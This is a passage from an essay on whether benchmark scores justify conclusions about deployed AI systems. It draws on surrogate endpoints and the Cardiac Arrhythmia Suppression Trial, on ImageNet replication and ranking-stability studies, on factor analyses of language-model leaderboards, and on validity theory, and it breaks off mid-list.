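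Researchers therefore have to show that the rat, not the mouse, is the right stand-in for people. To do that, they would seem to need to know already how aflatoxins affect people, and then they would not need the rat. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Some philosophers reply that a result in an animal is just a hypothesis to test in humans. That works when researchers can run the test, but they often use animals because they can't run it in humans.

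Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. A substance causes cancer through a chain of steps, and researchers may be able to study some of those steps in humans even if they can't study the whole chain. They should compare the species at the steps where an important difference is likely. They can also save effort by comparing a late step. If any difference at two early steps must show up at a third, a match at the third implies that the early steps match in the ways that matter.

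An important difference between mice, rats and humans was likely to be in how they metabolize aflatoxins, since metabolism often determines whether a chemical causes cancer. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison extremely effectively, but rats and humans did not. In the livers of living rats, the metabolized poison attached to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in a dish. This evidence showed that the rat was the better model for humans, and researchers obtained it without causing cancer in people.

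The comparison also suggests that the risk to rats is a lower bound on the risk to people, because less of the poison attached to DNA in rats than in human cells. But Trott points out that the rat cells were in living animals and the human cells were in dishes, so the difference might come from the setting rather than the species. Rat cells in a dish would have made a fairer comparison.

Process tracing breaks the circle because partial knowledge of the target can be enough, but researchers have to know which part matters. If they overlook a step where the species differ, they may reach the wrong conclusion even if they compare all the others correctly. Early in a research programme, they may not know the steps at all. Trott concludes from Steel's book that many, and perhaps most, extrapolations in biology and social science are probably premature.

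Experimenters treat a result from a validated stand-in as legitimate but partial evidence about the target. They regard the conclusion as a partly justified hypothesis and keep testing it. Textbook explanations especially need this caution because they combine results from many different stand-ins, each of which requires its own extrapolation.

The circle is easier to escape for AI systems than for poisons. A company can observe its product in use after release, and it may have records from an earlier version. Before release, it could apply Steel's method by comparing intermediate steps. With a coding system, for example, it could check whether the system finds the right file and reproduces the fault as often for customers' past requests as for test items. The comparison would be most informative at steps where test and use probably differ, such as working out what a vague request means.

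### Surrogate endpoints

In clinical trials, the stand-in and the target are both measurements on the same patients. The target, called the true endpoint, is the outcome that matters to patients, such as death or disability, and it may take years to appear. The stand-in, called a surrogate endpoint, comes earlier, and researchers use it to draw conclusions about the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. Baker (2017) observes in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect* that surrogates can speed up the evaluation of new treatments but may also mislead.

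The statistician Ross Prentice gave the first formal definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). Under his deliberately restrictive definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint.

To make this checkable, Prentice stated conditions that statisticians write in terms of a hazard rate, the rate at which an event such as death occurs among people who have not yet had it. Let $\lambda_T(t)$ be the hazard of the true endpoint $T$ at time $t$, let $S(t)$ be the patient's surrogate measurements up to that time, and let $Z$ be the treatment group. In the notation of *Informed decision-making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, the main condition is

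$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t), Z) = \lambda_T(t \mid S(t))$$

This means that if two patients have the same surrogate measurements, they have the same risk whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must capture everything the treatment does to the true endpoint. It must also predict that endpoint, so that knowing the surrogate changes the estimated risk:

$$\lambda_T(t \mid S(t)) \neq \lambda_T(t)$$

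Finally, a treatment that changes the surrogate must thereby change the average risk of the true endpoint.

A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome shows only that one predicts the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that 6% of heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 2% of those with few. If the extra beats cause the additional deaths, a drug that suppresses them would reduce deaths in the first group from 6% to 2%. But if damaged heart muscle causes both the beats and the deaths, the drug removes only a sign of the damage, and 6% still die. If the drug is also toxic enough to add three percentage points, 9% die.

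The correlation among untreated patients is the same in all three cases, so a doctor could not identify the real case from data on those patients alone. Prentice's main condition does distinguish them. In the two bad cases, patients who have few extra beats because of the drug die at a rate of 6% or 9%, while patients who had few to begin with die at a rate of 2%, so the treatment has an effect on deaths that the surrogate does not capture.

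In practice, researchers often use a simpler checklist. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies it to a drug for multiple sclerosis, to find out whether relapses in the first year can stand in for lasting disability at two years. The checklist has four conditions:

1. The treatment significantly improves the true endpoint.
2. The treatment significantly improves the surrogate.
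3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are significantly correlated.
4. The effect on the true endpoint is no longer significant after adjustment for the surrogate.

Researchers can check the first condition only in a trial that measured the true endpoint, so they face the extrapolator's circle again. A small trial may also seem to meet the last condition because it failed to detect an effect that remains after the adjustment.

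Even a surrogate that meets the criteria may not lie on the causal path from treatment to outcome. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria do not account for factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is therefore not the same as holding that value fixed in an experiment. This can cause a "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment harms patients.

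Statisticians disagree about how useful Prentice's criteria are. Molenberghs (2002) notes that they are hard to verify and are equivalent to Prentice's own definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as dead or alive. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, says the definition drew attention to the need for formal validation, but suggests that it may have made people too pessimistic about finding a good surrogate. A 2024 reporting guideline, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use.

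### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The invented example above is based on a real case. Heart-attack survivors who have many premature heartbeats are at higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, but nobody knew whether suppressing them saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested three of the drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) against placebo.

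According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial enrolled survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs to find out whether any of them suppressed the beats, which they measured with a portable heart recorder. By 30 March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients for this phase. A drug suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and the investigators randomly assigned these patients to continue on an active drug or to receive a placebo.

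This design makes the trial an unusually direct test of the surrogate. Every patient in the comparison had already responded to treatment, so the drugs could not fail merely because they left the heartbeat unchanged. The investigators then followed the patients for ten months on average. The results for encainide and flecainide were as follows:

| Outcome | Active drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
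|---|---|---|---|
| Death from arrhythmia or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) | 3.6 (1.7 to 8.5) |
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) | 2.5 (1.6 to 4.5) |

The difference in total deaths was about one additional death for every 22 patients treated. The drugs increased the kind of death that doctors had hoped to prevent by suppressing the beats. The investigators stopped this part of the trial and concluded that doctors should not give either drug to such patients, but said nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients.

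The final analysis confirmed the harm. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reports that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The investigators still could not explain how the drugs caused the excess deaths. Knowing that the surrogate had failed was enough to stop using these drugs, but not to predict which others would cause the same harm.

*The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1990) reports that drug companies' earlier data on more than 3,000 patients who took encainide or flecainide gave no indication of such a serious effect. The deaths surprised the trial's monitoring board when it reviewed the results in April 1989, according to the editorial *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Heart attack survivors are at some risk of dying whatever drug they take, so the extra deaths were hard to recognise without a randomly chosen placebo group.

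The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, CAST-II, and changed the entry rules to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. They also stopped that trial early, because of excess deaths in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992).

### Rules for working with a stand-in

Medical researchers kept using surrogates after CAST, since waiting for deaths in every trial would delay good treatments along with bad ones. Statisticians developed ways to validate a surrogate against the true endpoint using data from past trials. Baker's criteria, for example, apply when several earlier trials have measured the same surrogate and the same true endpoint. Each trial supplies two numbers, the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true endpoint. If these effects are correlated across trials, researchers can use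 the effect on the surrogate in a new trial to predict the effect on the true endpoint, with a margin of error.

Each trial counts as one data point here, regardless of how many patients it enrolls. A trial with thousands of patients may show that those with extra heartbeats are more likely to die, but it supplies only one pair of treatment effects, one on extra heartbeats and one on deaths. For a benchmark, the equivalent of a trial would be a change to the system, such as a new release, and the pair would be the change in its score and the change in some outcome among users. Some AI developers have begun to check forecasts across successive model releases. A developer with only two or three releases on record has very few pairs, however many questions the benchmark contains.

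A surrogate also needs to be validated again for each new kind of intervention. One that works for one drug may work for another that acts through the same pathway, but a drug with a different mechanism can affect patients in ways the surrogate doesn't reflect. Steel describes interventions that also alter the system they act on. In one of his examples, a government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to harvest rice twice a year, and at first nearly everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring their poorer neighbours. A correct description of the village economy before the project would not have predicted these effects, because the project changed the relationships on which the description was based.

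A new training method is an intervention in this sense. A company may have a coding score that has so far tracked customer satisfaction. If it then trains a model specifically on problems like those in the test, the score may rise with little benefit to customers. The earlier pairs of scores and satisfaction measurements remain accurate, but they concern a different training method, so the company needs new ones.

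For the same reason, researchers keep measuring the target after validating a stand-in. The CAST investigators discovered the harm because they counted deaths as well as heartbeats and compared the deaths with those in a control group. A company can count complaints or abandoned tasks in its product's records far more cheaply than it could run a clinical trial. Those records are less conclusive than death counts, though, since users don't always notice or report a wrong answer.

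## The view that benchmarks rank systems correctly

A benchmark can misstate how often AI systems succeed and still rank them correctly, just as a bathroom scale that reads three kilos too high still shows which of two suitcases is heavier.

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt bases his scientific case for benchmarks on this possibility. He accepts most of the critics' points, including that benchmarks invite gaming, that models exploit quirks in the data, and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". But researchers made most of their progress by competing on them, so something about benchmarks must have worked. Hardt thinks it was the ranking, because the order of models proved far more stable than their scores. He therefore regards rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific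 product of benchmarks.

One of his examples is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. Researchers often tried new designs on it, then scaled up the promising ones for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10. Researchers later confirmed that popular models rank in much the same order on both data sets, despite this heavy use of such a small one.

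### Compass and certificate

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks are usually talking about different uses of a score. A developer checking whether a change has improved a model needs a compass, which only has to point in the right direction. Koyejo writes that a benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass". Someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs a certificate, which requires the level of the score to be meaningful.

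In 1967 Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, which people carry out during development to improve something, from summative evaluation, which they carry out at the end to judge whether it works. The same data set can serve either purpose. Problems arise when people use a score produced for one purpose to serve the other without new evidence, for instance when a regulator takes a score that researchers used to compare training methods and writes it into a rule as a pass mark.

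Who bears the harm from a misleading benchmark also depends on how it is used. A developer who uses one to guide development may waste a training run, but if a benchmark used to certify a system is wrong, the harm falls on users who had no part in the measurement. A company that doubts a benchmark can run a pilot before committing. Regulators have less room to experiment, and developers will optimise for whatever standard they set. Practitioners seem to recognise the difference. In interviews that Koyejo cites, Hardy and colleagues found that everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but people in product and policy work often considered them inadequate for substantive decisions.

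Koyejo does not claim that every benchmark ranks systems correctly. A ranking can hold under one kind of change but not another, so its defenders need to show which changes it holds under.

### A second test set for ImageNet

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment on ImageNet, in which a model has to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 classes. By 2019 researchers had been competing on the same images for almost ten years, and many suspected that their models had become good at those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by following the original recipe to make a new test set:

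1. They collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing site that the makers of ImageNet had used, and kept to images uploaded in a similar period.
2. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at grids of 48 images and select those that showed a given object. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected it is its selection frequency.
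3. They hid some original ImageNet images in every grid, which told them how often the same workers would select those.
4. They drew ten new images per class so that the selection frequencies matched the originals, removed mistakes by hand, and ended up with 10,000 images.

They then ran a decade's worth of published models on both sets. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed:

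| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

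By this formula, a model that scores 80% on the old images scores about 68.6% on the new ones, and a model that scores 70% on the old images scores 57.5%. The gap between them grows slightly, from 10 points to 11.1.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because with 10,000 images the margin of error is at most about one point. Overfitting, in which researchers tune their models to the old test images, is also an unlikely explanation. It should have caused the largest drops in the newest models, which came after the most tuning, but their scores fell slightly less than those of older models. Recht and colleagues concede that overfitting might have contributed about equally to every model's drop, an effect their experiment could not detect.

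Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test it, they drew two more sets from the same candidates. On the images that workers had selected most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test, while on the matched set it was 11.8 points lower. The images in both sets were correctly labelled. Switching between two reasonable ways of choosing images therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A figure such as 83% for the rate at which a model recognises objects depends partly on how someone chose the photographs.

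### Why an order can survive a harder test

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how levels can fall while ranks hold. They present it as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty $\tau$, and every AI model has a skill $s$. The chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which climbs from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy of a model with skill $s$ is

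$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Two models with skills of 1 and 1.5 score 76% and 86% on a test with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. On a harder test, with $\mu = 0.5$, they score 64% and 76%. Both scores drop by at least 10 points, but the more skilled model is still ahead. It would be ahead on any test of this kind, because accuracy always rises with skill $s$.

The result depends on the assumption that each model has only one skill. In the earlier example of easy and hard requests, no single number describes how the two systems differ, which is why their order could reverse. A ranking will transfer to new tasks if the systems differ mainly in general skill, but it may not if each has its own strengths.

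### Which orders carry over

The ranking of models on ImageNet has held up under larger changes than a new sample of Flickr photographs. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, recreated the data set by searching the captions of LAION, a huge collection of images from the web. The images within each class were far more varied than ImageNet's, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the rankings still remained stable.

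Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a data set to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in scale. They trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Each also improved on its predecessors by a similar amount.

This is strong evidence about designs, but customers use a finished model. Salaudeen separates the two cases in a later talk, *What Benchmarks Really Measure*. Researchers who compare methods only want to know which is better, and they can find out using data far from any practical use. Someone who evaluates a finished model usually wants to know how good it is at a task, and a test that does not match that task can be arbitrarily misleading. Today's commercial models also differ in design, training data and much else, so it is hard to tell from a ranking which method deserves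 the credit.

The ranking of finished models sometimes changes from one task to another. *LOVM* (2023) covers vision-language models, which relate images to text. Their order varied across data sets, which a single ranking by ImageNet accuracy could not show. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) tests how well image classifiers match people's ratings of how much a distorted picture differs from the original. As ImageNet accuracy rose, agreement with the human ratings first improved and then got worse. Shallow networks and networks whose training had stopped early agreed best with the ratings, so the top ImageNet model would have been a poor choice for judging image quality.

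Hardt himself doubts that the stable rankings of the ImageNet years extend to language models, partly because some models were trained on far more material like the test than others. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test to even out their preparation. This makes the comparison fairer, but it ranks specially trained versions of the models, which customers may never use.

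Hardt also worries about leaderboards that combine many tasks into one ranking, because the order of two systems can depend on which others are included. Suppose a leaderboard adds up each system's places on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. System A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, for a total of 4, and system B has a total of 5. Two weaker systems then join, finishing last on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6, so B takes the lead with 5, although neither A nor B has changed. He reports that adding weak models can reorder the top contenders on popular multi-task benchmarks. Averaging the raw scores would avoid this problem, but it treats a point on one task as worth the same as a point on any other.

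### One factor behind twelve benchmarks

If language models differed mainly in one general skill, benchmarks on different subjects should rank them in similar orders. Zhu (2026) examined this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests every model under a single harness. The snapshot, from 6 July 2026, had 421 configurations with enough scores to use, each being one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Of the study's twelve benchmarks, four imitate paid or practical work, such as professional assignments and banking procedures, and Zhu calls these economic. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve.

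The benchmarks produced closely matching rankings of models. The average rank correlation over all pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Every pair had a positive correlation, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

Zhu then used factor analysis, a method that psychologists developed for human test scores. If pupils who do well in one exam tend to do well in all of them, a single hidden number per pupil can account for most of the pattern in their marks. Factor analysis looks for a small set of such numbers, called factors. For a model's standardised score $z_j$ on benchmark $j$, it assumes

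$$z_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \lambda_{j2} f_2 + \dots + \varepsilon_j$$

The $f$'s are the model's hidden factors. Each $\lambda$, called a loading, measures how strongly the benchmark depends on a factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part specific to that benchmark. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, which is the variation that the factors explain.

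Analysts also need a rule for how many factors to keep, since even random numbers produce some apparent pattern. Zhu keeps a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The first factor explained as much variation as 9.53 of the twelve benchmarks, compared with 1.79 in random data. The second explained 0.91, less than the 1.57 that random data can yield, so Zhu kept only the first.

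One strong factor does not prove that models have one general ability. Several separate abilities that all improve over time would also make the scores rise together. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor ($R^2 = 0.505$), and Zhu repeated the analysis after removing from every score the part that release date predicts. Altogether the study had five tests, with thresholds set in advance:

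| Prediction | Threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | More than 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Passed |
| That factor tracks release date | $R^2$ of at least 0.30, the highest of the factors | 0.505 | Passed |
| Removing the date trend weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Failed |
| Economic benchmarks have their own factor | The rule keeps a factor on which all four load mainly | No such factor | Failed |
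| Several factors predict economic scores better than one index | Interval excludes zero, and most of the four improve | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055), three of four clearly | Passed |

The date-trend test failed very narrowly, with a fall of 14.9 points, but the uncertainty around that figure matters more, ranging from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With one row per model instead of one per configuration, the fall was 24.1 points, which would have passed. There are too few data to show how much of the general factor comes from newer models being better at everything.

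For the last test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven, once from their average and once from three factors. Using the factors reduced mean squared error (ΔMSE) by 0.037, which lowered the typical error from about 0.47 to 0.43 standard deviations. The gain is small because the average alone already explained 77% of the variation. Two linear methods showed this gain, but with two decision-tree methods the factors predicted worse than the average, and Zhu's plan did not specify in advance which method to use. The linear methods fitted better, which is a fair reason to prefer them.

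The fourth and fifth results are compatible because the tests have different thresholds. A new factor has to stand out from noise in just 96 rows of data, while a small, consistent improvement is enough to show better prediction. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the improvement was not limited to economic benchmarks. Zhu concludes that one index captures most of what distinguishes models but misses enough to justify publishing the scores separately.

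This mostly supports the ranking view, but release dates matter. When a leaderboard includes models released many months apart, the ranking largely reflects how new they are, which a buyer could learn from the release dates alone. Buyers usually choose among models available at the same time, so Zhu recommends comparing models within one release window.

### Predicting one score from others

If a few hidden numbers determine most scores, a developer should be able to run a few benchmarks and calculate the rest. Suppose a model of ability $a$ scores $50 + 10a$ on one benchmark and $30 + 20a$ on another. A model that scores 65 on the first has an ability of 1.5, so it should score 60 on the second. Mathematicians call a table of scores with this structure low-rank, where "rank" means the number of hidden factors, not the order of the models.

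Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, applied the idea to a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, in which public sources supplied only 23.3% of the scores. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them, and two factors worked best. The first orders models by overall strength. The second separates kinds of task, with coding and long documents at one end and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Their method, BenchPress, first puts the scores on a common scale and then predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

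$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + (\bar{x}_{m} - \bar{x}) + (\bar{x}_{b} - \bar{x}) + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

The formula starts from the overall average and adjusts it for how strong the model is and how easy the benchmark is. The last two terms adjust for how well the model's two factors, $u$, match the benchmark's, $v$.

BenchPress predicted the rest of a model's published results from its scores on five well-chosen benchmarks, with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure somewhat understates the error, because the researchers picked the five benchmarks using the same table and counted the five known scores as predictions with no error. In a harder test, BenchPress used only models released before the one being predicted, plus five randomly chosen scores for the new model. The median error across 27 models was 4.83 points, again counting the known scores as exact.

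The completed table also preserved the order of the models fairly well. With half of each model's scores hidden, it ranked pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs that were not tied. Models with close scores are the hardest to rank, and close scores are common among the leading models that a buyer is likely to be considering.

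Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, called the Capabilities Index. Such an index assumes that models lie along a single scale and that a model higher on the scale will tend to do better on every benchmark, so it cannot represent one model being better at coding and another at mathematics. The studies above suggest that a single scale is a good approximation but misses some differences between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite an analysis of Epoch's index by Greg Burnham, who found a general-capability factor plus a remainder that depended on which company had made the model.

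### Agreement with other benchmarks and agreement with use

All of this evidence compares benchmarks with other benchmarks. Zhu's data contain no deployment outcomes, and Zhu says neither kind of test shows whether scores predict performance on natural professional tasks. Similarly, in the heart-drug trial described earlier, agreement between two recorders on the number of extra heartbeats would not have shown whether suppressing those beats saved lives.

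Still, agreement between benchmarks is some evidence that their rankings will hold in deployment, just as rough similarities between species were useful evidence in the case of the squid's nerve. If models keep roughly the same order from physics problems to simulated banking, it would be a little surprising if that order changed greatly in a real bank. Models might rank on a customer's work much as they would on another benchmark.

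But benchmarks may agree for reasons that do not apply to that column. Zhu's scores all come from one operator and one harness, and a model that works poorly with that harness could lose points on every test. Developers watch the same well-known benchmarks and can train for many of them at once, which would raise a model's scores on all of them but help users less. Most benchmarks also set tasks that are fully specified from the start, whereas a customer may leave out important details and change the request later.

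BenchPress's predictions get worse when a benchmark has few known scores or is not closely related to any other benchmark. A customer's own work starts out with no scores, so nobody can calculate how it relates to the general factor. The customer could start collecting scores by measuring a few models on real requests.

### What a rank leaves out

Even a perfectly reliable ranking does not show how often a system fails. The top model in the ImageNet experiment fell only from first place to third on the new images, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%. A company that had hired just enough staff to correct 17 errors per hundred images would have had far too few.

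Developers deciding whether to release a system need to know how often it fails. If a hospital can tolerate one dangerous answer in 10,000, knowing that a system gives fewer of them than its competitors doesn't help, because even the top-ranked system might be far above that limit. Estimating the rate requires a different kind of evidence, such as forecasts from records of real conversations.

This objection does not refute Hardt's view, since he claims only that benchmarks rank models, and many decisions are choices between models. A company that has already decided to buy a coding assistant, whatever its failure rate, only has to pick the best one available. If two candidates cost the same and one scores clearly higher on several relevant benchmarks, choosing that one is reasonable.

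However, the reply applies to fewer purchases than it seems to. Prices usually differ, so the buyer needs to know how much better one system is than another. A system that succeeds on 90% of requests ranks above one that succeeds on 88% and above one that succeeds on 60%, but paying double for it makes sense only if the alternative is the 60% system, if at all. The buyer may also be able to keep the work with people, and a system's rank among other systems is not enough to compare it with them.

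Data could settle the remaining claim, that among systems on sale at the same time, the one that ranks higher on benchmarks also does better in use. A company could take six systems released within a few months of each other, assign incoming requests to them at random, and record how many of each system's results its staff accept. Without random assignment, staff would give the hardest requests to the system with the best reputation. The company could then count how many of the 15 possible pairs of systems the benchmark puts in the right order.

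One company's 15 pairs would not be enough, since they share the same six systems and the same kind of work. Others would have to repeat the test with different work. Benchmarks should also order the pairs correctly more often than simpler rules do, such as always choosing the newest or most expensive system. Buyers could safely use benchmarks to choose if they ordered clearly different systems correctly about nine times in ten, as BenchPress does for hidden scores. Being right little more than half the time would be barely better than choosing at random.

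## The view that every use of a score needs its own argument

People use benchmark scores to decide more than which system is better. A researcher may conclude that a training method works, or a government may conclude that a model is dangerous enough to regulate. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score alone supports none of these conclusions, and that each needs its own argument, with evidence for its assumptions. They take this idea from validity theory, which psychologists and education researchers developed to justify what they conclude from intelligence tests and school exams.

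### Valid tests and valid uses

Validity theorists disagree about what can be valid. On one account, which Freiesleben and Zezulka illustrate with the work of the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, validity belongs to the measuring instrument or its results. For instance, a test might be valid because differences in the property it measures cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is valid in this sense because heat makes the mercury expand.

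Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, attributes validity to an interpretation or use of a score. An accurate temperature reading of 39°C is good evidence that a child has a fever, but weak evidence that she has flu, and it hardly helps a doctor choose a medicine.

Suppose that skill at repairing code causes the scores on a coding benchmark. On Borsboom's account the benchmark is then valid, however people use it. Kane would still want separate evidence before a bank used the scores to choose a product. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow Kane because they want to know which conclusions people may draw from scores, but they regard the two accounts as complementary. Borsboom describes what must be true for a measurement to work, and Kane describes how to justify a conclusion from it.

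Kane's account suits benchmarks because people often use the same score for very different purposes, but it leaves Borsboom's question open. For an abstract ability such as reasoning, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require a theory of what the ability is and how it relates to other abilities. They doubt that anyone yet has such a theory for language models.

### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise their position in a formula:

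$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $F$ is a set of models, $M(F)$ is the measurement of their performance, $A$ stands for additional assumptions, and $I$ is the inference someone wants to draw. The formula means that the measurement and the assumptions together must imply the conclusion.

In the earlier coding example, a system repaired 80% of 500 faults. A company might conclude that the system will repair about 80% of the faults in the company's own code. The company would have to assume that its faults are no harder than those in the test, that its programmers will run the system with the same tools, and that its reviewers will accept whatever passes the hidden tests. If any of these assumptions is false, the measurement is still correct, but the conclusion no longer follows.

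Checking such an argument takes four steps:

1. Define the conclusion precisely, including how widely it should apply.
2. State the conditions under which it would follow from the score.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports, and check it again.

If a company found in the third step that its own faults were harder than the benchmark's, it could make a weaker claim, for example that the new system will repair more faults than its current one. That claim also has conditions, but they are easier to meet.

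Kane compares the parts of an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed span can bring down the whole argument, so it makes sense to inspect the weakest first. Freiesleben and Zezulka identify five inferences that recur in many arguments:

| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do equally well on fresh items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, randomly drawn and numerous |
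| Extrapolation | It would do equally well on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data, and scores are informative about other metrics |
| Conceptualization | It does equally well at the task in general | The benchmark captures the essentials of the task, the data represent it, and the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | Nobody could do better than the best score | The models are diverse, the data are plentiful, and the relevant features have been measured |
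| Decision | People should act on the score by a certain rule | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to subgroups and has no harmful wider effects |

None of the five is specifically about a deployed system. Extrapolation is from one benchmark to others. Anyone who wants a conclusion about a product must add a step or count customers' requests among the "relevant benchmarks". The formula allows this, since $A$ can contain any assumption, but the person making the argument has to notice that the step is missing.

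### Progress on ImageNet

Between 2010 and 2015, the best reported error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% to 3.57%. The competition gave a model five guesses per image, so these rates are lower than those in the experiment by Recht and colleagues. Researchers interpreted the drop as progress on image classification in general, and Freiesleben and Zezulka use their scheme to test how much of that conclusion holds.

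The generalization inference is well supported, because results on the new test set by Recht and colleagues suggest that reuse of the old images was not the main reason for the lower scores.

The earlier experiments with new images showed that the extrapolation inference fails for error rates but mostly succeeds for rankings. Rankings also change little under different metrics. The size of a model's lead is less stable, and when experts listed every acceptable label for each image, one model's gains over another shrank.

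Conceptualization depends more on what classifying an image means than on data. Each ImageNet picture has one official label, although about 20% of them could reasonably have several. Counting an answer as correct if any of five guesses matches the label compensates for this, but with odd results. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" count as a success, while two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign count as an error, even if the dog is sitting in a street. The organisers also added 90 dog breeds to make the competition harder, so fine distinctions between dogs matter more in the score than in most uses of image recognition.

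Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore narrow the conclusion from error rates to rankings. They end up close to Hardt's position, but their argument covers only image classification. Making the same argument about language models would require new evidence for each step.

Using a low score also requires an argument. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of families since a child's birth to predict how the child's life had turned out by age 15. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. The evidence supports the conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, but not that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 features for each, and later interviews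 revealed causes that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family.

### What benchmark makers offer as evidence

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often the makers of language-model benchmarks give any such justification. Of 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, 2,189 had "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. The researchers used a language model to discard clearly unsuitable papers, which left 522. From these, 29 experts kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

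For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed set of questions about what the makers wanted to measure, which tasks they chose, how they scored the answers and what they concluded. The main results were as follows:

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
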